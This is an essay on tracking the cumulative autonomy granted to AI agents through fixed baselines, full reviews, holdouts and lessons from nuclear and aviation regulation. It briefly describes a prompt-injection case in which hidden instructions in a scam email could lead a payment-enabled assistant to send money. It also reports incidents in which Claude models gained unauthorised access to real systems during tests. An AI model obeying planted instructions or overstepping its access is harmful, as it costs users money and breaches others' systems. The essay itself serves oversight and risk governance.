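# Cumulative reviews of AI autonomy: fixed baselines, autonomy budgets, expiry dates and reversible launches

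## How small approvals add up to autonomy nobody reviewed as a whole

AI agents are software systems built on AI models that take actions as well as produce text. They run code, send messages, book appointments and spend money. Companies that sell them often release a cautious version first, then let it do more with each launch, and they approve each launch separately. After a year or two, the product may act alone in many ways that nobody considered together. A cumulative review makes a company examine all the autonomy it has approved, as well as the latest addition. Most experience with such procedures comes from other fields, including lawmaking, bank regulation and running large websites.

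### Autonomy, grants and incremental approval

Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person approving or directing each step. It differs from capability, which is how well the system performs a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make. A weak agent that runs unattended in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. The paper ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

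Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as emerging in a deployment from the combination of the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) states that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy allows. A product can therefore gain autonomy without a launch if its users stop reading the approval prompts.

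A grant is one decision that lets an AI system do something more without approval, such as sending email or spending money. The company can make a grant by changing the product for everyone, and a single user can make one by clicking "don't ask again". *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework for developing agents that organises grants by skill, with a separate level of autonomy for each. The agent starts by only observing, and after a set number of sessions it can move to the next level with just a person's authorisation. Every later promotion requires both evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation.

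Incremental approval means judging each new grant of authority by the change it makes to the current version. There are good reasons to do this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to widen an agent's authority one class of action at a time and to record approvals, corrections and outcomes separately for each class, since the classes carry different risks. A long run of harmless database queries is poor evidence that the agent will delete records safely. The same work warns that where failures are rare and serious, a team may never collect enough observations to justify wider authority, even if the record looks clean.

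A launch review ends up covering only the proposed change, for ordinary reasons. The team seeking approval has built one feature, and its tests compare the product with and without that feature. Earlier reviewers accepted everything else, so reopening their decisions looks like wasted effort, and those decisions may belong to another team. The current version is also the one people are using, which makes it the obvious control in an experiment. This is sensible for a single launch, but no one has a deadline for deciding whether the whole product should have this much autonomy.

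### Twelve compliant launches

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, an email assistant starts by drafting replies that its user reads and sends. At the start of each quarter, for six quarters, the company makes two launches, each containing one grant. The drafting version causes expected losses of $100,000 a year across all users, mostly from errors users miss before sending, and the number of users stays constant. The company's rule allows each launch to raise expected yearly losses by at most 10% over the current version.

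| Quarter | What the assistant may newly do without approval | Highest expected yearly loss under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send acknowledgements; archive newsletters | $121,000 |
| 2 | Send routine replies to colleagues; accept meeting invitations | $146,000 |
| 3 | Send routine replies to outside contacts; book meetings | $177,000 |
| 4 | Book restaurants; book refundable travel | $214,000 |
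| 5 | Book non-refundable travel; pay recurring bills | $259,000 |
| 6 | Pay invoices from known suppliers; pay new suppliers up to a limit | $314,000 |

If each of the twelve launches uses its full 10% allowance, every launch complies, but expected losses grow to 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times the starting figure. They pass double that figure at the eighth launch. The dollar allowance also grows, because the 10% applies to a larger sum each time. The first launch may add $10,000 a year and the twelfth about $28,500. If each launch may increase expected losses by a fraction r, n launches can multiply them by (1 + r)^n, so a stricter rule slows the growth but doesn't cap it. At 5% per launch, twelve launches could still raise expected losses to about 1.8 times the starting figure.

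The factor of 3.1 is a ceiling if the reviewers' estimates are accurate. Some launches would use little of their allowance, and a better spam filter might reduce losses. But the estimates could be too low, and small errors compound as the allowances do. If every launch added 12% where reviewers had estimated 10%, the final figure would be 3.9 times the original.

Tripled losses might also be acceptable, since an assistant that books and pays is worth far more to its users than one that drafts, but nobody at the company weighed the losses against that added value. If a team had proposed in the first quarter to go from drafting replies to paying new suppliers in one launch, the rule would have rejected the 214% increase. Reviewers in the sixth quarter can approve the same product because they compare it with the previous version instead of a fixed baseline, which is a recorded earlier state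 used as the comparison for many launches.

Permissions granted separately can also interact. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that reads untrusted content may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in it. If the assistant can only write drafts, a scam email with hidden instructions produces a strange draft, but once the assistant can also make payments, the same email can cause it to send money. Careful reviewers of the payment launch would count this risk because the assistant already reads outside email, but reviewers who looked only at the payment feature would miss it.

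### Evidence from coding agents

The most detailed measurements of granted autonomy come from software development, where agents spread early. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic examined Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action but let them switch to full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The gradual rise suggested to the researchers that users' trust was growing, although some users may just have been adjusting a cautious default to their preferences.

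The study also measured the length of turns, from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, but if better models were the only cause, it should have jumped at each release. It fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

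Users, not company reviewers, made most of these grants, session by session. So the study supports a narrower claim than the email example does. It suggests that autonomy in use can double in small steps without anybody deciding on the total.

It is harder to say whether oversight shrank at the same time. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, autonomy can grow without a loss of oversight. That is plausible for software, where a person can test the result. But the researchers concede that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It is also hard to tell from an interruption rate whether people stepped in when it mattered.

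*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Between February and September 2026, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, while interruptions stayed roughly flat. This does not contradict the earlier study, which compared users by experience and not by date, but it gives no sign that supervision grew along with delegation. Developers still corrected or rejected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, even when it wrote nearly all the code. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was 55 minutes over the whole period and fluctuated without rising steadily.

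People are also handing over larger tasks. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 2.1% of individual users in December 2025 sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. An AI classifier estimated those durations from a small sample of accounts, and task size is only a rough guide to autonomy, but a larger task usually involves more steps between human decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a Claude Code session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An expert's prompt led to about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice's.

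A survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues is less comforting. It found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy made up for it with closer review or extra safeguards. In 48 of 77 pairings of an activity with a type of agent action, those who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard showed a significant link between autonomy and safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general. Of all respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so the monitoring that Anthropic describes may well exist alongside careless approval.

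Anthropic's own later figures also point to careless approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

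Anthropic published these numbers to explain a launch. In auto mode, an automated classifier decides which actions may go ahead, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced the feature as an opt-in preview, when the default was still to ask before every file write and shell command. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

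This is an example of incremental approval in a real product, and a good deal of evidence about it has been published. The August comparison was with manual approval as people now practise it, after habit had made them less careful. By that standard the launch appears to reduce harm, so it would use none of the 10% allowed under the email company's rule. More autonomy does not always mean higher expected losses. But the comparison does not show whether the product's developer would have chosen the present level of autonomy if it had considered the total change from the version that asked for approval every time.

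Autonomy can also decrease. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents who said their organisation allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or was preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A month is a short time for organisations to have really reduced autonomy, and because the figure includes plans, some of the fall may reflect firms shelving plans to grant it.

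### Four remedies

There are four main proposals for keeping track of an AI product's total autonomy, and a company could combine them. In a periodic full review, the company compares everything the product may now do with a fixed baseline to see how far its autonomy has grown. An autonomy budget limits either the new grants in a period or all the grants in force. A sunset clause ends a grant on a set date unless someone renews it, so someone has to decide whether it should continue. Finally, a team can design its launches to be reversible and ask before each one whether it could be undone, which depends as much on the people who have come to rely on the assistant as on the software.

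## Comparing with a fixed starting point or with the latest version

The result of reviewing a product's total autonomy depends largely on what the company compares the product with. After the twelfth launch, the email company could compare its assistant with the previous version, with the version that only drafted replies, or with a rival's assistant. All three comparisons could be accurate and still give very different answers.

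### Kinds of baseline and kinds of risk

The drafting version can serve as the email assistant's fixed baseline because it stays the same no matter how many launches follow. A moving baseline, which the company's 10% rule uses, shifts after each launch to the newest version or to whatever competitors now offer.

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, and marginal risk is the difference between that total and a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines for AI models: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

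If all twelve launches use their full allowance, the email assistant's absolute risk is about $314,000 a year. Its marginal risk is $28,500 compared with the previous version and $214,000 compared with the drafting version. A marginal figure is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. That baseline doesn't have to change with each launch, since a company can measure marginal risk from a state it recorded years ago.

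"Re-baselining" can mean measuring everything that has changed since the original state, or it can mean adopting the current state as the new baseline, as project managers do with an outdated schedule. Here, re-baselining means a full review against the fixed baseline, and resetting the baseline means replacing it. When the email company re-baselines after the twelfth launch, it finds an increase of $214,000. If it resets the baseline instead, it records an increase of zero, although the assistant does exactly what it did the day before.

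### The argument for a fixed baseline

The argument has four steps:

1. Users bear the losses from everything the product does. A customer whose assistant pays a false invoice is no better off because the launch that allowed it was a small one.
2. A limit on each launch does not limit the total, because the allowances compound.
3. Someone at the company should decide how large the total may become. Otherwise the company can end up with a product that it would have rejected as a single proposal.
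4. To make that decision, people need a comparison that includes all the earlier changes, and a comparison with the previous version leaves them out.

The company should therefore make at least one regular comparison with a fixed baseline. Launch reviewers can still compare each feature with the current version. The original version need not have had the right amount of autonomy, because the baseline is only used to measure change, and the company may decide that the product should differ greatly from it.

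Measuring the current version directly against the original could reveal reviewers' errors that would accumulate if the company only added up the estimates from its launch reviews. A sceptic who prefers adding up the estimates still accepts the need for a fixed baseline, because the total is measured from the original version.

Suppose the company keeps its 10% rule and also caps expected losses at 50% above the original figure, or $150,000. After four launches that each use the full 10%, expected losses are about $146,000. The fifth launch, which lets the assistant send routine replies to outside contacts, would raise them to about $161,000 (1.1^5 is about 1.61), so reviewers stop it even though it complies with the 10% rule.

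The team can still redesign the feature to add less than about $3,600 a year, or reduce losses elsewhere in the product to make room. It can also ask managers to raise the ceiling, which would make them discuss the whole increase in the third quarter, before losses have tripled. The 50% figure is arbitrary, and a company that sets it badly will either block useful launches or never block anything. But even a badly chosen ceiling forces managers to discuss the total increase, which the 10% rule never does.

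### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

AI developers face the same choice when they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Many publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they apply. These frameworks are evidence of how AI companies choose baselines, but they concern dangerous models and were not written to control everyday permissions, such as letting an AI pay a bill.

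*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) divides the baselines in such frameworks into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which they used. It warns that with post-AI baselines, each new model can seem to add an acceptable amount of risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

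The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, describes the same problem in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It calls the problem "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but the small increases compound. The Forum, whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also saw drawbacks in what it called static historical standards. A developer that stayed at the 2023 risk level could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to keep to that standard unless the whole industry adopted it.

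The Forum left the question open. It suggested, as one approach, that developers keep their standards as stringent as the industry's current level and share enough information for others to do the same. This is still a moving baseline, which would hold standards steady only as long as no other developer lowered theirs.

Risk creep in this sense happens across companies, as each adds a model to the world's supply, whereas the email assistant's losses build up inside one product. The arithmetic is similar, but the second case is easier to remedy because one company can add up its own launches without anyone else's cooperation.

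### Safety frameworks that refer to competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of competitors' models. The references varied a good deal in strength:

- Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their own safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent or comparable ones.
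- Google DeepMind said it might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.
- Microsoft and Amazon considered how much a model added to existing tools. Microsoft explicitly included openly available models, while Amazon's wording left that unclear.

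Such clauses assume that one company's strict safeguards achieve little if a malicious user can turn to an unguarded model elsewhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply these clauses reliably. A company would have to establish what the rival's model can do, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections while it was still determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them.

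The reasoning is also much weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one unguarded model, so a second might add little risk. But an email assistant's mistakes harm its own users. If a rival's assistant already pays false invoices, a second assistant with the same fault causes further losses, except among users who would otherwise have chosen the rival's.

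One more risky system also appears to add less risk when the existing risk is already high, so a comparison with competitors can be most reassuring when total risk is highest. If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second developer nearly doubles the risk. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes three developers with an independent 80% chance each. Together they make catastrophe 99.2% likely, and without one of them the figure is still 96%. Each developer can then report a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points, despite being 80% likely to cause a catastrophe.

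Two of the six companies have since changed their documents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards. The policy keeps the thinking behind that clause in another form. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February rewrite dropped a commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

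The new policy also sets stricter requirements for arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and partly relies on other developers' risks to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how that affected its assessment. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more to implement, so comparison with rivals can also raise standards.

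OpenAI's competitor clause appears to remain in force. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) said that to use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has no such clause but leaves the Preparedness Framework in use. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI would revise the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a new model under that framework, the company still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

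### "Globally at least as good"

European transport regulation has a well-known rule called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues explain that under this rule, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the overall level of risk, so a new railway could be somewhat worse in one respect if it made up for that in another.

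GAMAB's baseline moves with the state of the art. When a safer signalling system enters service, the next one must be at least as safe, so the standard tightens as technology improves. A moving baseline becomes dangerous when it is combined with an allowance, as in the email company's rule, which permits a 10% increase over the previous version every time.

In practice, even GAMAB can let small increases in risk through, because no test can show that two systems are exactly equally safe. If the email company adopted the principle but its tests missed any increase in losses below 2%, twelve launches could each pass as "no worse" and together raise losses by 27%. An occasional comparison with the original version would catch a difference of that size.

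The standard could also fall if the industry accepted a more dangerous state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths, but a software company that sets its own rules could relax them without persuading a regulator.

### Objections to fixed baselines

Old baselines become less meaningful as the world changes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats evolve, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose scammers become more skilful, so that the drafting version would now cause losses of $130,000 a year if people still used it, and the current assistant causes $190,000. Losses have risen by $90,000 from the original figure, but only $60,000 of that comes from the new grants. The other $30,000 comes from the scammers' greater skill.

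The company can separate the effect of the new version from the effect of changed conditions if it has kept the old version working and tests both under present conditions. A baseline should include the software, its permissions and a set of test cases as well as a loss figure. The company should also record losses per user so that it doesn't mistake growth in customers for growth in risk.

Safety frameworks show that a developer can keep an old baseline while technology advances. Anthropic defines one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools of 2021. But such comparisons become harder to test each year, because study participants may have learned things from the AI tools that the baseline excludes.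 Eventually a company will have to replace even a carefully kept baseline.

Another complaint is that a fixed baseline ignores benefits. An assistant that pays bills can cause losses that a drafting assistant can't, but it also saves its users hours of work. The company therefore shouldn't treat the baseline as a target, but it can still measure added risk from it and weigh benefits in a separate step. Anthropic's policy includes such a step, requiring each risk report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the company counts benefits over the whole period, it should count added risks over the same period, because comparing two years of benefits with the risk of only the latest launch would make almost any product look good.

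The same complaint applies to competitors. If rivals already offer automatic payments, a company that refuses may lose its users to them and prevent very little harm. The company should take this into account where users really would switch. *marginal risk is bs* attacks this kind of reasoning in general by imagining a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would let that laboratory discount the risk because other laboratories are careless too. One person replied that AI developers instead justify their work by arguing that their involvement makes a good outcome more likely. That argument claims a benefit and does not make the risk smaller, so the developer should defend it as a benefit.

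The most practical objection is that total risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare, and even ordinary errors can go unnoticed for months. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, because evaluators often lack reliable knowledge of the right answer or the eventual outcome. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety arguments for AI often become claims that a system is no worse than what came before. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as a goal to build towards. It concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

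This is a strong case for measuring differences, but comparing with a fixed baseline also measures a difference. The company can give the drafting version and the current version the same thousand emails and compare the results without knowing the absolute risk of either. The main difficulty is that the two versions have fewer and fewer tasks in common. The drafting version never paid an invoice, so it provides no baseline for the assistant's payments. For those, the company needs a human baseline, such as how often users pay false invoices when they handle the bills themselves.

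A comparison also can't show whether the baseline was acceptable. Lee and colleagues note that the older systems in such comparisons were often never formally certified. A company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of absolute risk when it first records a baseline, and another whenever it replaces the baseline.

### When to reset the baseline

Resetting the baseline often can make a limit ineffective even though no one has repealed it. In the table, every launch uses its full 10% allowance, and the ceiling is always 50% above the baseline.

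| Launches | Expected yearly loss after the last one | Ceiling with the original baseline | Ceiling if the company resets after every fourth launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | $146,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 5–8 | $214,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 |
| 9–12 | $314,000 | $150,000 | $322,000 |

The ceiling stops the fifth launch when the original baseline is kept, but resetting the baseline every two quarters means that the ceiling never stops a launch and losses triple, as they did without a ceiling.

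A reset makes sense when the old baseline no longer works as a measure. The company may have discovered an error in the original figures, or the product may now serve such different users that a comparison has little meaning. Managers may also decide, after a full review, that the current level of autonomy is right and that future reviews should start from there. This last reason is the riskiest, because a team that only wanted more autonomy would give it too. A launch that has just hit the ceiling and a competitor's release are both poor reasons for a reset. Managers who want to allow the launch can raise the ceiling and keep the baseline, so that reviewers can still see the accumulated change.

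The company should carry out a full review before any reset and decide on the reset separately from any pending launch. The people who decide should not belong to a team that is waiting for approval. They should leave a record of:

- the old and new baselines, with the software version, permissions and test cases for each
- the measured change between them, in risks and in benefits
- the reason for the reset, who approved it and who objected
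- the total change since the very first baseline

AI companies already keep similar records for their safety frameworks. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to its governance framework, with justifications, within 30 days. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, along with a changelog that goes back to 2023. The October 2024 entry, for example, records that the company lengthened one interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

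A changelog like this is valuable, but each entry describes the changes from the previous version, so the log uses a moving baseline. To find out how much the policy has changed since 2023, a reader has to combine eight updates, one of them a complete rewrite. The last item in the reset record avoids this problem. If the email company resets after its eighth launch, the new baseline is $214,000, and the record should show beside it that expected losses are $114,000 higher than when the assistant only drafted replies.

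## Periodic full reviews of everything a system may do

A fixed baseline is useful only if someone compares the product with it, which is the purpose of a full review. Nuclear operators have done similar reviews for decades, and Anthropic now publishes recurring reviews of the catastrophic risks from its models. A company could review everyday permissions, such as paying bills, in a similar way.

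### The steps of a full review

Suppose the email company does its first full review after the twelfth launch. The reviewers begin by listing every grant in force. Launch records show the twelve grants the company made, but users may have added others by clicking "don't ask again". The reviewers should also search the logs for everything the assistant did without approval in the past month, and trace each kind of action to a decision. If they can't find the decision, nobody recorded the grant. They should also record each grant's limits, such as the largest payment it allows, because a better model can do more with an old permission.

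They then reconstruct the baseline and run it under present conditions. In the earlier example with more skilful scammers, the drafting version would now cause losses of $130,000 a year, and the current assistant causes $190,000. It also helps to test the current software with all twelve grants switched off. If that version causes $80,000, better software has cut losses by $50,000 and the grants have added $110,000. Comparing only the baseline and the current assistant would show a net increase of $60,000, little more than half of what the grants added. If the company has lost the old version, the restricted one can partly replace it, because comparing it with the current assistant still isolates the effect of the grants.

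Testing combinations of grants takes the most judgement. Twelve grants form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so reviewers have to choose which combinations to examine most closely. The most dangerous pairs tend to join a grant that lets outsiders influence the assistant with one that lets it spend money or send information. In the sixth quarter, for instance, the assistant gained permission to pay invoices from known suppliers and to pay new suppliers up to a limit. If one payment is enough to make a supplier "known", a scammer can get around the limit by sending a small invoice first and a large one a week later, even though each grant works as its reviewers intended.

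The reviewers also compare incidents and near misses (errors someone caught before they did harm) with those of the baseline period. They should compare rates per thousand actions, because the assistant now does far more than it did then. A fall in near misses can be a bad sign, because users who have stopped checking catch fewer errors.

A search for incidents can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records, and disclosed them in July. The search had missed a set of records that contained the fourth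 incident, from January. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Managers use this evidence to decide whether to keep, narrow or withdraw each grant. They should judge the total first, or the full review will become twelve small reviews in which every grant again looks acceptable. Suppose each launch had used its full allowance, bringing expected losses to $314,000 a year, and managers will accept at most $150,000. Withdrawing the four grants from the fifth and sixth quarters would only reduce expected losses to $214,000. The company would have to withdraw the eight newest grants to get below the ceiling if it started with the most recent.

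Narrowing a grant can be less disruptive than withdrawing it. The company could treat a supplier as known only after the user has personally approved a payment to it, which would close the invoice loophole and keep most of the convenience. The reviewers then have to repeat some of the combination tests, because a change to one grant can affect others.

Finally, the company records who disagreed and why. A useful dissent contains a prediction, for example that false invoices will cost users more than $20,000 in the next six months. Managers can check the prediction at the next review, and over time they learn whose warnings to take seriously. Anthropic's policy has a partial equivalent, in which staff comment on weaknesses and gaps in each draft risk report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy receive these comments before deciding whether to approve the report,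 and the board receives them afterwards.

### How often to review

A review scheduled by date takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem. The email company makes eight launches a year, so its expected losses could more than double between annual reviews. With half-yearly reviews, only four launches would fall between reviews, and expected losses could rise by at most 46%. Longer gaps also leave managers with harsher choices, such as withdrawing eight grants at once.

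Frequent reviews can become shallow, as Anthropic found before it lengthened the interval between its reviews. According to Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), the company finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days late, and the delay improved their quality.

Event triggers allow a faster response. The email company might require a full review after a serious incident, a change of underlying model or the first grant that lets the assistant spend money. But someone still has to judge whether an event is big enough, and a series of small launches, which full reviews are supposed to catch, may never qualify. The company could avoid this by requiring a review after every fourth grant, regardless of size, so that no team could escape review by splitting a large launch into small ones.

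Anthropic combines regular reviews with reviews triggered by more capable models. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The baseline for this trigger moves, because Anthropic can count the system card that accompanies a new model as a public analysis. A series of slightly better models might never trigger a separate analysis, but the regular report would still cover them.

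*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a broader mix of checks. Things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, would get periodic deep assessments. New releases and serious incidents would prompt further reviews, and automated monitoring would cover settings that can change any day. The paper also recommends that each audit finding state its assumptions and no longer count as valid once an important one fails. For example, the email company's reviewers might conclude that automatic bill payment is safe because users get an alert and can cancel within a day. If a redesign removes the alert, that conclusion no longer holds, even if the review was recent.

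### Long-term holdouts

Product companies can already measure the combined effect of many launches with a long-term holdout. In an ordinary A/B test, they give a new feature to one random group of users, withhold it from another and compare the two. The test usually ends when everybody gets the feature. In a long-term holdout, they keep a small random group on the old version through many launches. The difference between this group and everyone else is the joint effect of all the launches, including their interactions. Both groups face the same scammers and economy, so the baseline also stays up to date.

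One of the longest published examples is a nine-year experiment in which a random 0.5% of Facebook users never saw ads. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta, studied it in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. They recruited 53,166 users with and without ads, used choices with real money at stake to estimate how much each group valued Facebook, and found no significant difference. Facebook changed its advertising many times during the experiment, and the holdout made it possible to compare the accumulated result with no advertising at all. However, the survey covered only current users, so it left out anyone whom the ads had driven away.

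Holdouts also correct a bias in the sum of launch results. Lee and Shen (2018), who worked at Airbnb, explain in *Winner's Curse* that companies launch features whose tests looked good, and some of those tests looked good by luck, so the sum of the measured benefits is too high. The same bias would make harms look too small. If the email company approves launches whose tests showed losses under 10%, it will approve some harmful features that had a lucky test, and its launch estimates will add up to less than the true increase in harm.

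Holdouts are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose the assistant has a million users, of whom 10,000 keep the drafting version, and a disaster strikes one user in 100,000 each year. The company would expect about ten cases a year among the users with the full product and 0.1 in the holdout. Even if the drafting version were just as dangerous, the holdout would have a 90% chance of having no cases in a year. The company would have to investigate the ten cases individually to learn whether the grants had caused them.

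Harm to non-users can be missing from the comparison. When the assistant books tables that nobody uses, the restaurant loses money, but neither group of users reports a loss. Some harms also spread to the holdout. If scammers start writing false invoices designed to fool assistants, people with the drafting version will receive them too. Their losses rise, the gap between the groups shrinks, and the grants appear safer than they are. A company also can't ethically withhold security fixes from the holdout, so after a few years the holdout's version differs somewhat from the original.

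### Nuclear plants and the 737 MAX

The nuclear industry has long experience of full reviews. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends one for each plant about every ten years, in addition to inspections and reviews of individual modifications, partly because modifications and ageing can cumulatively reduce safety. Reviewers examine fourteen factors, including the plant's design, its actual condition, operating experience, human factors and the organisation's safety culture.

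They then consider all the findings together, in what the guide calls a global assessment. Weaknesses that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable in combination, and a strength in one area can sometimes make up for a weakness in another. This is like testing combinations of grants, but it also covers the people and procedures around the machine. The nuclear reviewers compare the plant with modern safety standards as well as with its original design. An AI company could do the same, since a product that has changed little from its baseline may still fall short of what people now know how to do.

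These reviews can lead to expensive work. In 2021, the French nuclear regulator made safety upgrades a condition for operating the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond forty years. But serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to show how many the reviews have prevented. The United States does not require periodic reviews and relies on continuous oversight, so experienced regulators disagree on whether a separate full review is needed. Ten years between reviews would in any case be far too long for a product that receives twelve grants in eighteen months.

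In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the Boeing 737 MAX without adequately assessing their combined effect. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modification of the 737, which it first certified in 1967, so the process concentrated on the differences from earlier versions.

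The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules for changed products. Those rules worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. The panel recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft and the people who fly and maintain it. The panel also recommended criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety requirements.

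Boeing expanded MCAS during development, extending it to low-speed flight and increasing how far it could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser at a time from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The panel found that the software was never evaluated as one complete function in the certification documents, and that scattered paperwork made it hard to tell whether the aircraft complied with the rules.

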